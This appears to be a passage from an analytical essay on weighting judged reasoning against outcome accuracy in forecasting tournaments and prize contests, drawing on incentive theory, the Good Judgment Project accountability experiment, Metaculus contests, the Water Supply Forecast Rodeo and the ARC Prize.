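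If a judge could recognise the best forecasters, a fairly small weight on its grades would correct this. A winning total of 23 against 25 is a lead of 0.02 per question, so at w = 0.3 the perfect forecaster would need a grade only 0.05 higher to overtake the lucky winner. But in the earlier example, a paragraph of padding added 0.1 to every judge's grade, so a lucky winner who padded would stay ahead unless the perfect forecaster padded too.

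### Trading noise against distortion

The formula for the best measurement assumes that people behave the same way whatever the weight. With ten questions, it gives w = 0.5. But at that weight, the forecaster in the earlier examples reports 80% instead of 70% and spends half the available time on the write-up. The case for using a judge is strongest in short contests, where luck matters most, but the high weight that reduces the effect of luck also gives forecasters the most to gain from pleasing the judge.

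The economist George Baker studied this kind of conflict by distinguishing noise from distortion in performance measures. A measure is noisy if it moves for reasons outside the agent's control, and distorted if it rewards a different mix of actions from the one the employer values. More data can reduce noise but not distortion. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite Baker's early result that an employer with a distorted measure does best to weaken the incentives attached to it.

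Baker's later work describes distortion as the angle θ between two vectors. One gives how much each action adds to the employer's real goal, and the other gives how much each action adds to the measure. If the agent's costs are quadratic and noise does not matter, the best contract achieves cos²θ of the surplus that a perfect measure would allow. In the earlier example of useful work and manipulation, the measure was e₁ + e₂ and only e₁ had value, so the angle is 45° and the best contract achieves half of that surplus.

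The same reasoning applies to w, the weight on the judged score. Suppose an hour of thinking raises both scores by one point, while an hour of polishing raises only the judged score by one point. Thinking then adds w + (1 − w) = 1 to the blended reward, and polishing adds w. Ignoring noise, the best contract achieves 1/(1 + w²) of the possible surplus, which is 92% at w = 0.3, 80% at 0.5 and 67% at 0.7.

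Noise matters because an agent who dislikes risk wants compensation for it. Let r be the strength of that dislike in Holmstrom and Milgrom's linear model. Combining the cost of noise with the cost of polishing gives a best weight of

w = (v/n) / (v/n + u + 1/r)

This is the measurement formula with one extra term. The opportunity to polish lowers the best weight by exactly as much as adding an error variance of 1/r to the judge's grades. If r is arbitrarily set to 10, the best weight falls from 50% to 33% for ten questions and from 7% to 3.5% for 137 questions. If polishing raises the grade twice as much as thinking does, the extra term becomes 4/r and the best weight for ten questions falls to 17%.

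As an agent's risk aversion, r, approaches zero, so does the best weight on the judge, because noise no longer does any harm and only the distortion remains. The calculation leaves out exaggerated forecasts. Accounting for them would lower the best weight further unless the grade ignores the stated probability.

### When only the winner gets paid

So far the agent has been rewarded in proportion to R. Many contests instead reward only the top scorers, which distorts forecasts even without a judge. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with one event and one prize. One forecaster believes the event has an 80% chance of happening, and the other believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first instead reports more than 90%,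 they win whenever the event happens, which raises their expected chance of winning to 80%.

People do behave this way. The winner of Kaggle's 2017 contest to predict American college basketball results told Kaggle that they had combined a model of the games with a model of competitors' likely entries, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five. The same incentive exists wherever rank brings status. The Good Judgment Project, for example, gave its top 2% of forecasters the title of superforecaster and paid for their travel to a conference.

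Adding a judge can give a forecaster who expects a lower grade a reason to gamble on a more extreme forecast. Suppose two rivals both believe an event has a 70% chance of happening, and one reports 70%. The other knows their rationale will be graded 0.1 lower, so at w = 0.3 they start 0.03 behind. If they also report 70%, they are certain to lose. If they report 80% and the event happens, their accuracy score is 0.96 instead of 0.91. That adds 0.035 after weighting, which is just enough to win.

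At w = 0.5 the deficit is 0.05, and exaggeration no longer works because even a report of 100% would gain only 0.045 if the event happened. But a report of 60% would gain 0.065 if the event didn't happen. The trailing forecaster's best strategy is therefore to report a lower probability than they believe, which gives them a 30% chance of winning. In practice, forecasters would have to guess their grades, but those who know they write badly could reason the same way.

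No fixed rule for choosing a winner can solve the problem completely. Witkowski and colleagues prove that if the reports and results fully determine the winner, honest reporting cannot always be strictly better than every alternative. Their solution is a lottery. With one event and two forecasters, each wins with probability

½ · (1 + own score − rival's score)

In the example above, the forecaster who believes 80% has a 50.5% chance of winning by reporting 80% and a 49.4% chance by reporting 95%. Honesty is now best, but the lottery picks the winner almost at random. For contests with many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues run one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the chance of choosing the most accurate forecaster approaches 100%.

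Basing the lottery on the blended reward would remove forecasters' incentive to gamble on rank but not their incentive to lean towards the judge, because they would still be maximising their expected R.

*Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* describes a practical difficulty with lotteries. If the chances of winning are too equal, people can copy the crowd's forecast and do no work, but if the chances favour the top few too strongly, people again have an incentive to gamble. A commenter on the post, speaking for the forecasting site Metaculus, preferred longer contests and thought that having more than 20 questions would probably make it very unlikely for anyone to win through extreme forecasts. Longer contests may discourage deliberate gambling, but luck still decided contests of 100 questions in Aldous's simulation.

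Exaggeration can occasionally help the organisers. Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical result from 2013 in which the simple average of strategically exaggerated forecasts is more accurate than that of honest ones. Averaging tends to pull forecasts too close to 50%, and exaggeration offsets that. Organisers can get the same benefit by collecting honest forecasts and moving the average away from 50% themselves.

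### Different weights on the same teachers

American schools offer data on how different weights perform. The Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project, which the Gates Foundation funded, studied about 3,000 volunteer teachers. Trained observers graded videos of their lessons, which gives a judged score. Gains in students' results on state tests, adjusted for earlier results and background, give an outcome score. The project also surveyed students. The MET project's *Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching* (2013) compares four ways of weighting the three measures. These are the results for English in middle schools:

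| Tests / observers / surveys | Reliability from year to year | Correlation with state test gains | Correlation with gains on harder tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% / 2% / 17% | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| 50% / 25% / 25% | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| 33% / 33% / 33% | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 25% / 50% / 25% | 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

The researchers chose the weights in the top row to best predict gains on state tests. Cutting the weight on tests from 81% to 50% made the ratings much more stable and only a little worse at predicting those gains. It also slightly improved predictions of gains on harder tests, which asked students to write and analyse. Giving observers half the weight reduced all three figures compared with equal weights. Observers' ratings alone predicted gains much less well, with correlations of 0.14 for state tests and 0.25 for the harder ones, even after four full lessons.

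Results for other groups were broadly similar, except in elementary school mathematics, where the weights that best predicted state test gains also best predicted gains on the harder tests (0.31, against 0.25 with equal weights). A judge's grades did not reliably add information about outcomes that the tests missed.

In the project's technical paper, *A Composite Estimator of Effective Teaching*, Mihaly, McCaffrey and colleagues (2013) found that the best weights depended mainly on the outcome being predicted, so reliability matters less than the measurement formula suggests. In middle school mathematics, the main observation rubric had a reliability of 0.67, compared with 0.85 for state test gains and 0.90 for student surveys. It still received most of the weight when the aim was to predict teachers' scores on another observation rubric.

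Mihaly and colleagues also estimated that, without random error, the main observation rubric and state test gains would have a correlation of between 0.17 and 0.41, depending on the grade level and subject. The correlation would be 1 if both measured the same skill. Judges and outcomes therefore mostly measure different things, which makes the formula (v/n)/(v/n + u) a poor guide to setting these weights. Equal weights favour whatever the measures have in common, while a heavy weight on one favours what only that one measures.

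Organisers must then decide what they value. In a review for NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, Rothstein and Mathis argue that each measure captures a distinct part of teaching, and that the project's data provide little evidence about which part matters most.

The comparison also cannot show how teachers would respond to different weights, because the researchers calculated all four composites from the same recorded lessons and tests, without varying the weights teachers worked under. The MET project warns that a heavy weight on one measure could lead teachers to neglect other parts of their work. These figures are evidence about measurement and do not test for that or other responses to incentives, such as exaggerated forecasts.

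Researchers can test those responses directly in reinforcement learning by training copies of the same model with different weights. In the *GDPO* experiments, for example, halving the weight on brevity barely changed the model's behaviour. The ten-hour example suggests a possible reason. When returns barely diminish, changing the weight has no effect until the weight crosses a threshold, and then behaviour changes abruptly. But brevity is much easier to check than reasoning, and two weights are too few to show whether such a threshold exists.

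## Forecasting tournaments that graded explanations and accuracy

The Good Judgment Project's accountability experiment is the most direct test of a blended reward on people. It ran from August 2014 to June 2015, in the fourth year of a tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. The researchers randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers to three groups of about equal size. They told the outcome group that only accuracy would count, the process group that only the quality of their forecasting process would count, and the hybrid group that both would count equally.

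The tournament asked 137 questions over ten months, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Forecasters gave probabilities, wrote rationales and could update both until a question closed. About a third of them worked alone and the rest in teams, but each of the three rules had a similar effect on both, so the figures below combine them. The groups differed in what the researchers held them accountable for, but everyone took the same 90-minute course on the ten pieces of advice in the project's CHAMPS KNOW checklist.

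### What the process score measured

The process score ran from 0 to 100, and half of it came from counting behaviour. The researchers searched three years of earlier tournament data for habits that went with accuracy and chose four:

- how often a forecaster updated each forecast
- how many links their rationales contained
- how often they clicked on news stories in the platform
- how many "key comments" they wrote, meaning rationales they had marked as especially useful

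For forecasters in teams, the researchers also measured things such as the length of their forum posts. They explained the general method but kept the exact list of measures secret, which made the counts harder to game.

The other half came from the 1-to-5 usefulness ratings described earlier, which other forecasters gave each key comment without seeing the probability. These raters were not competing with the writers and could not see the writers' names. The researchers also corrected for leniency. If a rater's marks averaged half a point above other people's for the same comments, the researchers subtracted half a point from all of that rater's marks.

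In the hybrid group, the stated weights were 0.5 on accuracy, 0.25 on counts of behaviour and 0.25 on judged reasoning. The evaluation put "equal weights on process and outcomes", but judged reasoning was only half of the process score. Forecasters in this group also received their process and accuracy scores separately, so they had some freedom to choose which to try to improve.

### Accuracy of the averaged forecasts

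The researchers averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages on 135 questions. The Brier scores in this table are on the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better:

| | Outcome | Hybrid | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score of the averaged forecast | 0.277 | 0.297 | 0.330 |
| Views of a rationale that led the reader to update | 8.2% | 9.9% | 10.6% |
| Forecasters who stayed in the tournament | 85% | 81% | 80% |

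The process group did significantly worse than both other groups. It trailed the outcome group by 0.053, while the hybrid group trailed the outcome group by 0.020, or 38% as much. The hybrid group's deficit is about 0.010 on the 0-to-1 scale. The earlier formula for distorted reports happens to give the same loss for one example at equal weights, but the experiment cannot show whether exaggeration, time spent on comments or something else caused the deficit.

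All three groups became more accurate as a question approached its end, but the outcome group improved most. Between the first and last day of a question, the hybrid group fell a further 0.032 behind the outcome group, and the process group a further 0.042. This is surprising for the process group, because frequent updating was one of the habits that raised its scores. The direction of this result is more trustworthy than its precision, because the analysis scored each group's average every day and a crowd's forecast usually changes little from one day to the next. The data therefore contain much less independent information than the number of daily scores suggests.

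The hybrid group also fell further behind the outcome group over the ten months by one measure of accuracy, but not by another. The gap in Brier scores did not widen (the change was −0.002, with a standard error of 0.005), but the gap in the plain distance between forecast and result grew by 0.054. The process group lost ground by both measures.

The Brier score is more trustworthy here. Under plain distance, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely gets the best expected score by exaggerating to 100%. A group could therefore improve its distance score without improving its Brier score just by making bolder forecasts. This may have happened in the outcome group, though the published averages are not enough to confirm it.

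### Accuracy of individual forecasters

The differences between individuals were much smaller. Process forecasters had Brier scores 0.018 worse than outcome forecasters, a barely significant difference that was not significant when measured by plain distance. The two groups were about equally accurate at the start of the season, but the outcome group was more accurate on later questions.

Hybrid and outcome forecasters did not differ significantly by either measure, early or late. The estimated difference in Brier scores was only 0.002, but its standard error was 0.009, so the data are compatible with a hybrid disadvantage as large as the one found for the process group. The researchers' conclusion that hybrid accountability performed on a par with outcome accountability throughout is therefore too strong. *Supplementary Examples and Analyses*, the experiment's appendix, reports a separate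 analysis of forecasters who answered at least five questions. In that analysis, the hybrid group was 0.037 standard deviations behind the outcome group, and the process group was 0.098 behind. The hybrid difference is again not significant, but it is 38% of the process difference, the same proportion as for the averaged forecasts. The blend most likely reduced accuracy slightly, by too little to detect in individual scores.

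A crowd's average forecast can lose more accuracy than its individual members do. On a yes-or-no question, the squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the members minus the variance of their forecasts. The crowd's error therefore rises if its members become less accurate, and also if their forecasts become more alike, because fewer of their errors cancel. If process forecasters converged on similar answers, that would help explain why their group deficit (0.053) was about three times their individual deficit (0.018). However, the two figures come from different statistical models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

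### Good habits as targets

The process score rewarded habits that had predicted accuracy for three years, yet the process group, which had the most reason to adopt those habits, made the least accurate forecasts. The appendix shows the same pattern with the training advice. Forecasters ticked boxes to show which of its ten concepts they had used, averaging 1.6 per rationale. Those who ticked one more concept on average were 0.04 standard deviations more accurate, and this relationship was similar in all three groups. But the process group was less accurate than the outcome group at any given number of ticks. By these figures, a process forecaster would have needed to tick about two and a half more concepts per rationale than an outcome forecaster to be equally accurate (0.098/0.04).

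Forecasters whose comments earned higher usefulness ratings tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.27. Rewarding useful comments would not necessarily improve accuracy, however. Careful forecasters may write useful comments because they have already done the research, in which case rewarding the comments does not produce the research.

Raters scored the process group's comments 0.17 points higher than the outcome group's on the five-point scale, and the hybrid group's 0.14 higher. *Supplementary Examples and Analyses* reports that these advantages shrank to 0.01 and 0.05, neither of them significant, after adjusting for the length of the comments and the number of concepts ticked. The raters could not see the ticks, but they could see the length, which also had a large influence on ratings in the later study by Karvetski and colleagues. The extra reward for explanation therefore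 produced longer comments that applied more of the checklist, with little sign that raters noticed any other improvement.

### What readers gained

Longer comments can still be useful if they help other people. The researchers measured this by letting the raters update their own forecasts on the same questions and name the comment that prompted the change. In the appendix's example, a forecaster gives a 15% chance that anyone will announce a no-fly zone over Syria, explaining that it would need hundreds of aircraft, cost about $1 billion a month and lack a UN mandate. A reader rates the comment 4 and lowers her own forecast from 30% to 15%. No one announces a no-fly zone, so her Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale improves from 0.09 to 0.02.

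Readers updated their forecasts after 8.2% of the times they viewed a comment by an outcome forecaster, compared with 9.9% for hybrid forecasters and 10.6% for process forecasters. The differences between the outcome group and the other two were highly significant. About 85% of all updates made the reader more accurate, and the average gain per update did not differ significantly between the groups.

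The process group's comments were therefore more persuasive, but the updates they prompted were no more likely to help. They still did more good in total because they prompted more updates. Per 1,000 views, outcome comments led to 82 updates, of which about 70 helped. Hybrid comments led to 99, of which about 84 helped, and process comments to 106, of which about 90 helped. An organisation that wants its analysts to inform each other might accept a slightly less accurate author in return for about 20% more helpful updates among readers.

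Some of the 85% may not be due to the comments, because readers who return to a question a few weeks after their first forecast also know more recent news, and updating would often improve their forecast anyway. That should affect all three groups equally, so it does not undermine the comparison between them.

### Limits of the experiment

The experiment tried only one blend, a 50/50 split that the researchers call an agnostic choice. They leave open whether a different weight would change how people learn and perform. With only three rules to compare, nobody can tell whether a weight of 0.1 on explanations would have been harmless, or whether the harm rises steadily with the weight. Because the process score also included behaviour counts, the process group's poor results could come from chasing links and clicks, writing for the raters, or caring less about accuracy. Separating these causes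 would require a group whose process score came entirely from the raters.

Feedback also arrived at different times. Outcome forecasters got an accuracy score whenever one of their questions resolved, about three times a month. Process forecasters got their scores monthly. For the first three months, these scores covered only the behaviour counts, and forecasters saw examples of highly rated comments instead of ratings of their own. According to the letter explaining the system, ratings might not arrive until the end of the season. Process forecasters learned how their questions had turned out, but got no detailed accuracy scores until the season ended. Since the outcome group's lead over the process group grew with time, faster and clearer feedback might explain part of it. Hybrid forecasters trailed the outcome group by less, but feedback explains that gap less well because they received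 accuracy scores just as promptly.

The appendix's sample letter to process forecasters first describes their condition as "judged on the accuracy of your forecasts (outcome)", but then explains the process score at length. This may be a copying mistake. If the researchers sent the letter in this form, some process forecasters may have kept working for accuracy, which would make the measured difference between the groups too small.

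More people dropped out of the hybrid and process groups than out of the outcome group. If the least committed forecasters left, those who remained in the hybrid and process groups would be slightly more motivated, and grading process would harm accuracy more than the measured difference indicates. If the people who left were those who cared most about accuracy and disliked writing for raters, the measured difference would overstate the harm.

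The weakest comparison is with people who had no accountability. Their averaged forecasts scored 0.411, against 0.282 for an outcome group. Both groups used a platform separate from the main tournament. The published account describes assignment on that platform as random in one place, but in another it describes assignment to the no-accountability group as not random. That group also received no training or feedback. Lack of training probably matters little, since untrained outcome forecasters in the main tournament did as well as trained ones (0.269 and 0.277), but lack of feedback could matter a great deal.

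The researchers nevertheless used this comparison to estimate that outcome accountability improved accuracy about twice as much as process accountability did. The factor of two is unreliable because it combines a randomised comparison with a doubtful one. *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), a dissertation supervised by Good Judgment Project co-founder and psychologist Philip Tetlock, also gives reason for caution. In its experiments, accountability generally failed to improve performance on tasks with a lot of randomness, and sometimes made it worse.

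Finally, the tournament suited people who learn from results because it offered more than 130 questions with clear answers in under a year. Where answers are fewer or slower, forecasters paid for accuracy would have less to learn from, and grading their process might compare better.

### Hybrid accountability in the laboratory

A later study, *What I do or how I do it* (2021), asked whether combining the two kinds of accountability makes people more willing to try something new. Hybrid forecasters in the Good Judgment experiment outperformed only the process group, but the study cites the experiment as evidence that they outperformed both other groups.

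In the study's laboratory experiment, 227 business students ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. In each round they chose a location, a colour, a price and a recipe, and then saw their profit. A letter from the previous manager gave settings that earned about 90 units a round and mentioned that he had never tried another location. Students could keep the manager's settings or explore, which the researchers defined as moving to a new location or making large changes there. Before starting, each student learned whether they would have to justify their profits, their strategy, both or neither to a researcher in another room. No one actually had to justify anything.

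Students who expected to justify their strategy explored in more rounds (p = 0.02). This effect seemed to depend on also having to justify profits. Adding the strategy question significantly increased exploration among students who had to justify their profits, but made no significant difference among the others. However, the difference between these two effects was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

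A second analysis covered when students stopped exploring. At any given point, students who expected to justify their profits were 1.48 times as likely to stop as those who did not, and students who expected to justify their strategy were 0.61 times as likely. Combining the two had no detectable additional effect (p = 0.46). If the two effects multiply, students who expected to justify both would stop at nearly the same rate as students with no accountability (0.90 times). On this reading, having to justify strategy cancelled the caution from having to justify profits and did little more.

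The researchers also dropped 16 students, 15 of them from the outcome condition, because their answers showed that the instructions had not worked as intended. Removing people after random assignment, and mostly from one condition, weakens the comparison. Two surveys of employees gave different results. In the first, of 361 people, those who felt accountable for both process and results reported more exploration than the separate effects of each kind of accountability would predict. The second, of 438 people, showed no such effect.

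This evidence bears on blended rewards only indirectly. The students expected to talk with someone whose standards they did not know, whereas tournament forecasters are scored on published criteria. And the study measured exploration, which is useful only if a better location exists and is otherwise wasteful. The study suggests why asking for explanations might help people who would otherwise stick to a safe routine, but it does not show that a blended reward makes their answers more accurate.

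### Separate prizes in the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup awards separate prizes for accuracy and comments rather than combining them in a single score. According to *The Metaculus Cup Series Is Live, $5,000 Prize Pool* (christian, 2025), the Cup launched with $3,500 for accurate forecasts and $1,500 for the ten best comments. The top comment earns $300, the next three earn $250, $200 and $150, and the other six earn $100 each. One person can win several comment prizes, but can't win more once their comment winnings reach $750.

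The judges' criteria include clear reasoning, new information and a strong case against the community's forecast. They also consider "Changed My Mind" votes from readers, which resemble the updates that the Good Judgment researchers counted. Metaculus says a comment can win even if it argued in the wrong direction. This rule protects good reasoning from bad luck, but only if the judges can follow it. Comments remain eligible until the end of the tournament, when many questions have already closed. Judges who choose then will know which arguments turned out to be right and may show outcome bias.

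Separate prizes can still draw time away from forecasting. The Cup's comment pool is less than half the size of its forecasting pool, but it may be easier to win. In *Will a participant reach the $750 comment prize cap* (2025), a question Metaculus ran during the summer 2025 Cup, participants listed only four or five serious competitors for the comment prizes, and nobody reached the cap. With ten prizes and so few serious writers, an hour spent on a good comment could pay better than another hour of research on a forecast. No one has compared the Cup with an otherwise identical tournament without comment prizes, so the size of any effect is unknown.

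### Paying for persuasion when results are decades away

Some questions will not have an answer for decades, so organisers lack most of the outcome score. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had this problem in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months forecasting catastrophic risks from sources such as nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They worked individually and in teams over four stages, with incentives both to forecast accurately and to write rationales that made other people's forecasts more accurate. In the recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers offered between $2,000 and $10,000 depending on engagement and accuracy, and asked for explanations that would persuade others "in the right direction".

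Nobody could check the direction for distant questions, so the organisers used "intersubjective accuracy", which measures how well someone predicts other participants' forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Tetlock, 2022) had proposed such measures to supplement ordinary accuracy scores, including for judging how insightful an explanation is. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes bonuses for participants who both wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted others' forecasts. Requiring both resembles the product rule more than the weighted sum.

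This substitute has a weakness that real outcomes lack. Someone who persuades the group moves its forecasts towards their own view, which makes those forecasts easier for them to predict. Unless participants must predict the others' forecasts before the discussion begins, persuasion could be rewarded twice, even when the argument is wrong.

The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and incentives to share their best arguments. Accuracy on short-term questions did not show which group should have changed its views. By mid-2025, 38 of these questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy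 in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

Participants who commented on the results gave practical reasons why views had moved so little. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and found that writing readable notes took extra effort. Replies often took more than a week, and by then this participant had forgotten the details. Many other people's notes also seemed hastily written. Another participant doubted that anyone changes their mind on such complicated subjects through comment threads. These are a few people's recollections, but they suggest that the bonus did not reliably produce good explanations.

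The tournament had no comparison group without the bonus, so it cannot show whether the incentive improved the rationales. The contrast with the Good Judgment experiment is also less sharp than it looks, because readers in that experiment left their forecasts unchanged after about nine in ten views, and the questions were about the next few months, on which few readers had firm opinions to defend.

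### Tournaments in 2026

Recent contests mostly keep judged reasoning and accuracy separate. Metaculus's (2025) general rules allow prizes based on an accuracy formula, on a panel applying published criteria, or on both. In a policy contest for students whose winners were due in January 2026, Metaculus (2025) offered $7,000 for accuracy and $3,000 for commentary. Judges from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a contest partner, chose the commentary winners for qualities such as clarity, substance and usefulness to decision-makers. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest 2026* (2026) does not grade explanations and divides $10,000 according to the forecasts that stood on 17 January.

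Tournaments for AI forecasters use explanations differently. In the spring 2026 season of Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026), which had a $58,000 prize pool, every bot had to post its reasoning with each forecast. Like the pass-or-fail format checks described earlier, this requirement is a condition of entry, and a bot gains nothing from it by writing a more impressive rationale.

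A contest in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup rewarded reasoning without asking anyone to grade it. Hickman (2026), in *Announcing the Question Links Contest for Metaculus's Spring Cup, $5k Prize Pool*, invited participants to record links between forecasting questions. Metaculus would run a bot for each participant who created at least one link, and the bot would use that person's links to forecast. The $5,000 in prizes depended on how well these bots did against a baseline bot that used no links.

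Under this rule, a link that sounds convincing but misleads the bot lowers its author's chance of a prize. The Good Judgment researchers measured something similar when they checked whether readers became more accurate after an update, but the contest bases its prizes on that improvement. Basing prizes on it brings back the noise of outcome scores, since a useful link can look bad after an unlikely result. The rule also gives no credit for an explanation that would help a human reader but not the bot.

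## Grant and prize judging

The Good Judgment Project had more than 130 resolved questions to score in under a year. Many prize contests have fewer independent results, and a grant panel has none when it makes its decision, so both rely more on judges. Nobody ran a second version of any prize discussed here under different rules, so the prizes' rankings cannot show how changing the weight on judged reasoning would have affected behaviour.

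### Scoring river forecasts with 260 true values

The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs dams across the American West, sponsored the Water Supply Forecast Rodeo in 2023 and 2024. DrivenData, a company that hosts data science competitions, managed the contest and its $500,000 in prizes. Entrants built models to forecast how much water would flow past each of 26 sites over a season, usually April to July. Each forecast included a middle estimate, a low estimate that the true flow should fall below 10% of the time, and a high estimate that it should fall below 90% of the time.

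DrivenData scored these numbers with quantile loss, measured in thousands of acre-feet, where lower is better. For the high estimate, each unit of actual flow above the forecast adds 1.8 to the loss, and each unit below it adds 0.2. An entrant minimises the expected loss by forecasting the level the flow has a 90% chance of staying under, because 1.8 times the 10% chance of a higher flow equals 0.2 times the 90% chance of a lower one. Entrants therefore do best by reporting their honest estimate, as they do under the Brier score.

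In the first stage, the models "forecast" ten past years that the organisers had held back. DrivenData's *Problem description* gives forecast skill 70% of the marks and rigor 30%, so w was 0.3. Rigor meant a sound physical or statistical basis for the method, including precautions against overfitting. In *Rankings for the hindcast stage*, a forum thread started by mmiron, an organiser explained that judging was included because ten years at 26 sites provide only 260 true values, too few to rely on the leaderboard alone. The models made about 7,000 forecasts, but all the forecasts for one site and year share a single true value. Neighbouring rivers also share the same winters, so the 260 values are not fully independent.

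Judges could also catch a fault that improved a model's accuracy score. The test years were the odd years from 2005 to 2023, and entrants trained their models on other years. A model that used snow or weather data from far enough back could pick up information about a test year during training. This leakage would lower its error on past seasons without helping it forecast the next one. The organisers allowed some data from before the current year, but entrants had to show that it caused no leakage, and judges marked down reports that didn't. This rigor grade passes Holmström's test for a useful signal because it adds information that the leaderboard lacks.

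Qi writes in *Meet the winners of the Water Supply Forecast Rodeo Hindcast Stage* that 29 teams submitted working code and 12 of them filed the report needed for a prize. The three winners were also the three most accurate entrants, in the same order, with losses of 87.8, 90.8 and 101.6.

Despite this agreement, the judges could still have affected the ranking. If the organisers had scored skill as the best loss divided by the entrant's own loss, the runner-up would have earned 0.967 for skill against the winner's 1, a gap worth 2.3 points out of 100 in the total. A rigor grade 8 points higher out of 100 would have closed that gap. The third-placed team would have needed a 32-point lead in rigor to reach first place. With this scoring, the judges could easily have swapped the top two, but they probably could not have moved the third-placed team into first.

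It also doesn't show that rigorous methods were more accurate. The judges considered both the skill scores and the reports, so outcome bias may have raised the rigor grades of the accurate models. To test whether rigor predicts accuracy, the organisers would have needed to grade the rigor of all 12 reports blind and compare those grades with later results.

### The lowest error in third place

For the largest prizes, entrants updated their models, wrote longer reports, and cross-validated the models on 20 past years, predicting each year with a model trained on the others. Moshontz and Qi's *Meet the winners of the Forecast and Final Prize Stages* lists what the panel considered: cross-validation results, live forecasts for 2024, rigor, innovation, generalizability, efficiency and scalability, and the clarity of the report. The announcement gives no weights, though an organiser told entrants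 on the forum that clarity counted for 10%.

The entrant rasyidstat had a cross-validation loss of 79.5, while most other competitive entries scored between 85 and 90. Yet rasyidstat came third and received $50,000, half as much as the winner.

| Team | First stage | Live forecasts, 2024 | Final prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| oshbocker | 3rd | 1st | 1st |
| ck-ua | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| rasyidstat | 1st | 3rd | 3rd |

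The final order matches the order of the live forecasts exactly, so accuracy in 2024 may have decided it. The judges may instead have favoured oshbocker and ck-ua for their methods, or both factors may have counted. Without the component scores, nobody outside the panel can tell which explanation is right.

If the live forecasts did decide the order, the panel relied heavily on a small sample. One season at 26 sites produces 26 true values, compared with 520 in the cross-validation. No model can have seen the answers to live forecasts, which matters to a funder that will use the models next year. But a single unusual winter can reverse the order of two similar models. Entrants could also improve their models after the live stage began. In the winners' announcement, rasyidstat attributes a gain of about 5 units since the first stage to extra data and better snow estimates, so the live results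 may partly reflect an older model.

The organisers also offered five $10,000 bonuses for strong performance in particular regions, difficult river basins or early forecasts, and rasyidstat won four of them. Including the third prize from the blended ranking, rasyidstat received $90,000, more than the $75,000 that ck-ua received for second place.

The contest included a separate $75,000 competition for explaining forecasts to water managers. Its judges graded sample summaries on usefulness, clarity, rigor and innovation. The winner, kurisu, came fourth for the overall prize, and the runner-up, kamarain, was not among the five overall winners. The judges especially liked kurisu's charts, which showed why a forecast had changed since the previous one and why its range was wide or narrow. Such explanations make a forecast more useful, but an error score cannot measure them.

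### Guessing what the panel wants

Early on in the Rodeo's forum, an entrant called mmiron asked whether someone could rank in a prize-winning position and go unpaid because of the judges. An organiser replied that entrants should not think of leaderboard ranks as prize-winning positions. The organisers had not yet published the criteria, and mmiron answered that without them it was impossible to decide whether the contest was worth the time.

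After the criteria were published, mmiron still worried about approaching the analysis from a different perspective than the judges expected, and described doing "too much guess work" about the report's focus in a thread started by kurisu, *Defining the conditions for "Discussion of Performance"*. The organiser replied that the reports were mainly supporting information "to convince judges about the merits of your models". The organiser was describing judged reports honestly, but was also in effect telling entrants that persuasion is rewarded.

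Patil and colleagues found that people who do not know their evaluators' standards often respond by thinking more carefully. The Rodeo suggests that they may also put in less work. In the thread *Final Prize Stage details*, progin reported little motivation to improve a model while the rules for the final stage were unclear. Another entrant thought their chance of a prize was low and asked for $500 to compensate unsuccessful teams for writing reports. The organisers had no plans to pay for participation, or to give feedback on the first reports before entrants wrote the next ones. These are complaints from a handful of people, and progin went on to win fifth prize, so the lost effort may have been small.

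Only 12 of the 29 teams with working code filed a first-stage report. This is poor evidence that writing deterred the others, because teams could skip the report and still compete in later stages, and those far down the leaderboard had little reason to write one.

The Bureau's earlier contest on mountain snow, the Snowcast Showdown, gave separate prizes for real-time predictions and for modelling reports, as Dorne writes in *Meet the winners of the Snowcast Showdown competition*. The report prize went to oshbocker, who came fifth on accuracy, while the teams in second and third place were the same for both prizes. Accuracy was scored on more than 42,000 measurements, so the organisers had less need for judges to reduce noise, although many of the measurements came from the same survey flights and were far from independent. The top five entries were also close together on accuracy, so a blended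 reward could have let the reports decide their order.

### The ARC Prize paper award

The ARC Prize goes much further towards judging. It is a contest built on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles designed to test whether an AI system can work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples. It has prizes for the highest scores and a separate award for papers. ARC Prize (2025) graded each paper from 0 to 5 on six equally weighted criteria:

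- accuracy on the leaderboard
- universality, or whether the method would work on other problems
- progress, or how much the paper raises the chance of anyone reaching 85%
- theory, or how well it explains why the method works
- completeness
- novelty

The judged score therefore had a stated weight of five sixths. The paper award was also larger than the award for top scores ($75,000 versus $50,000).

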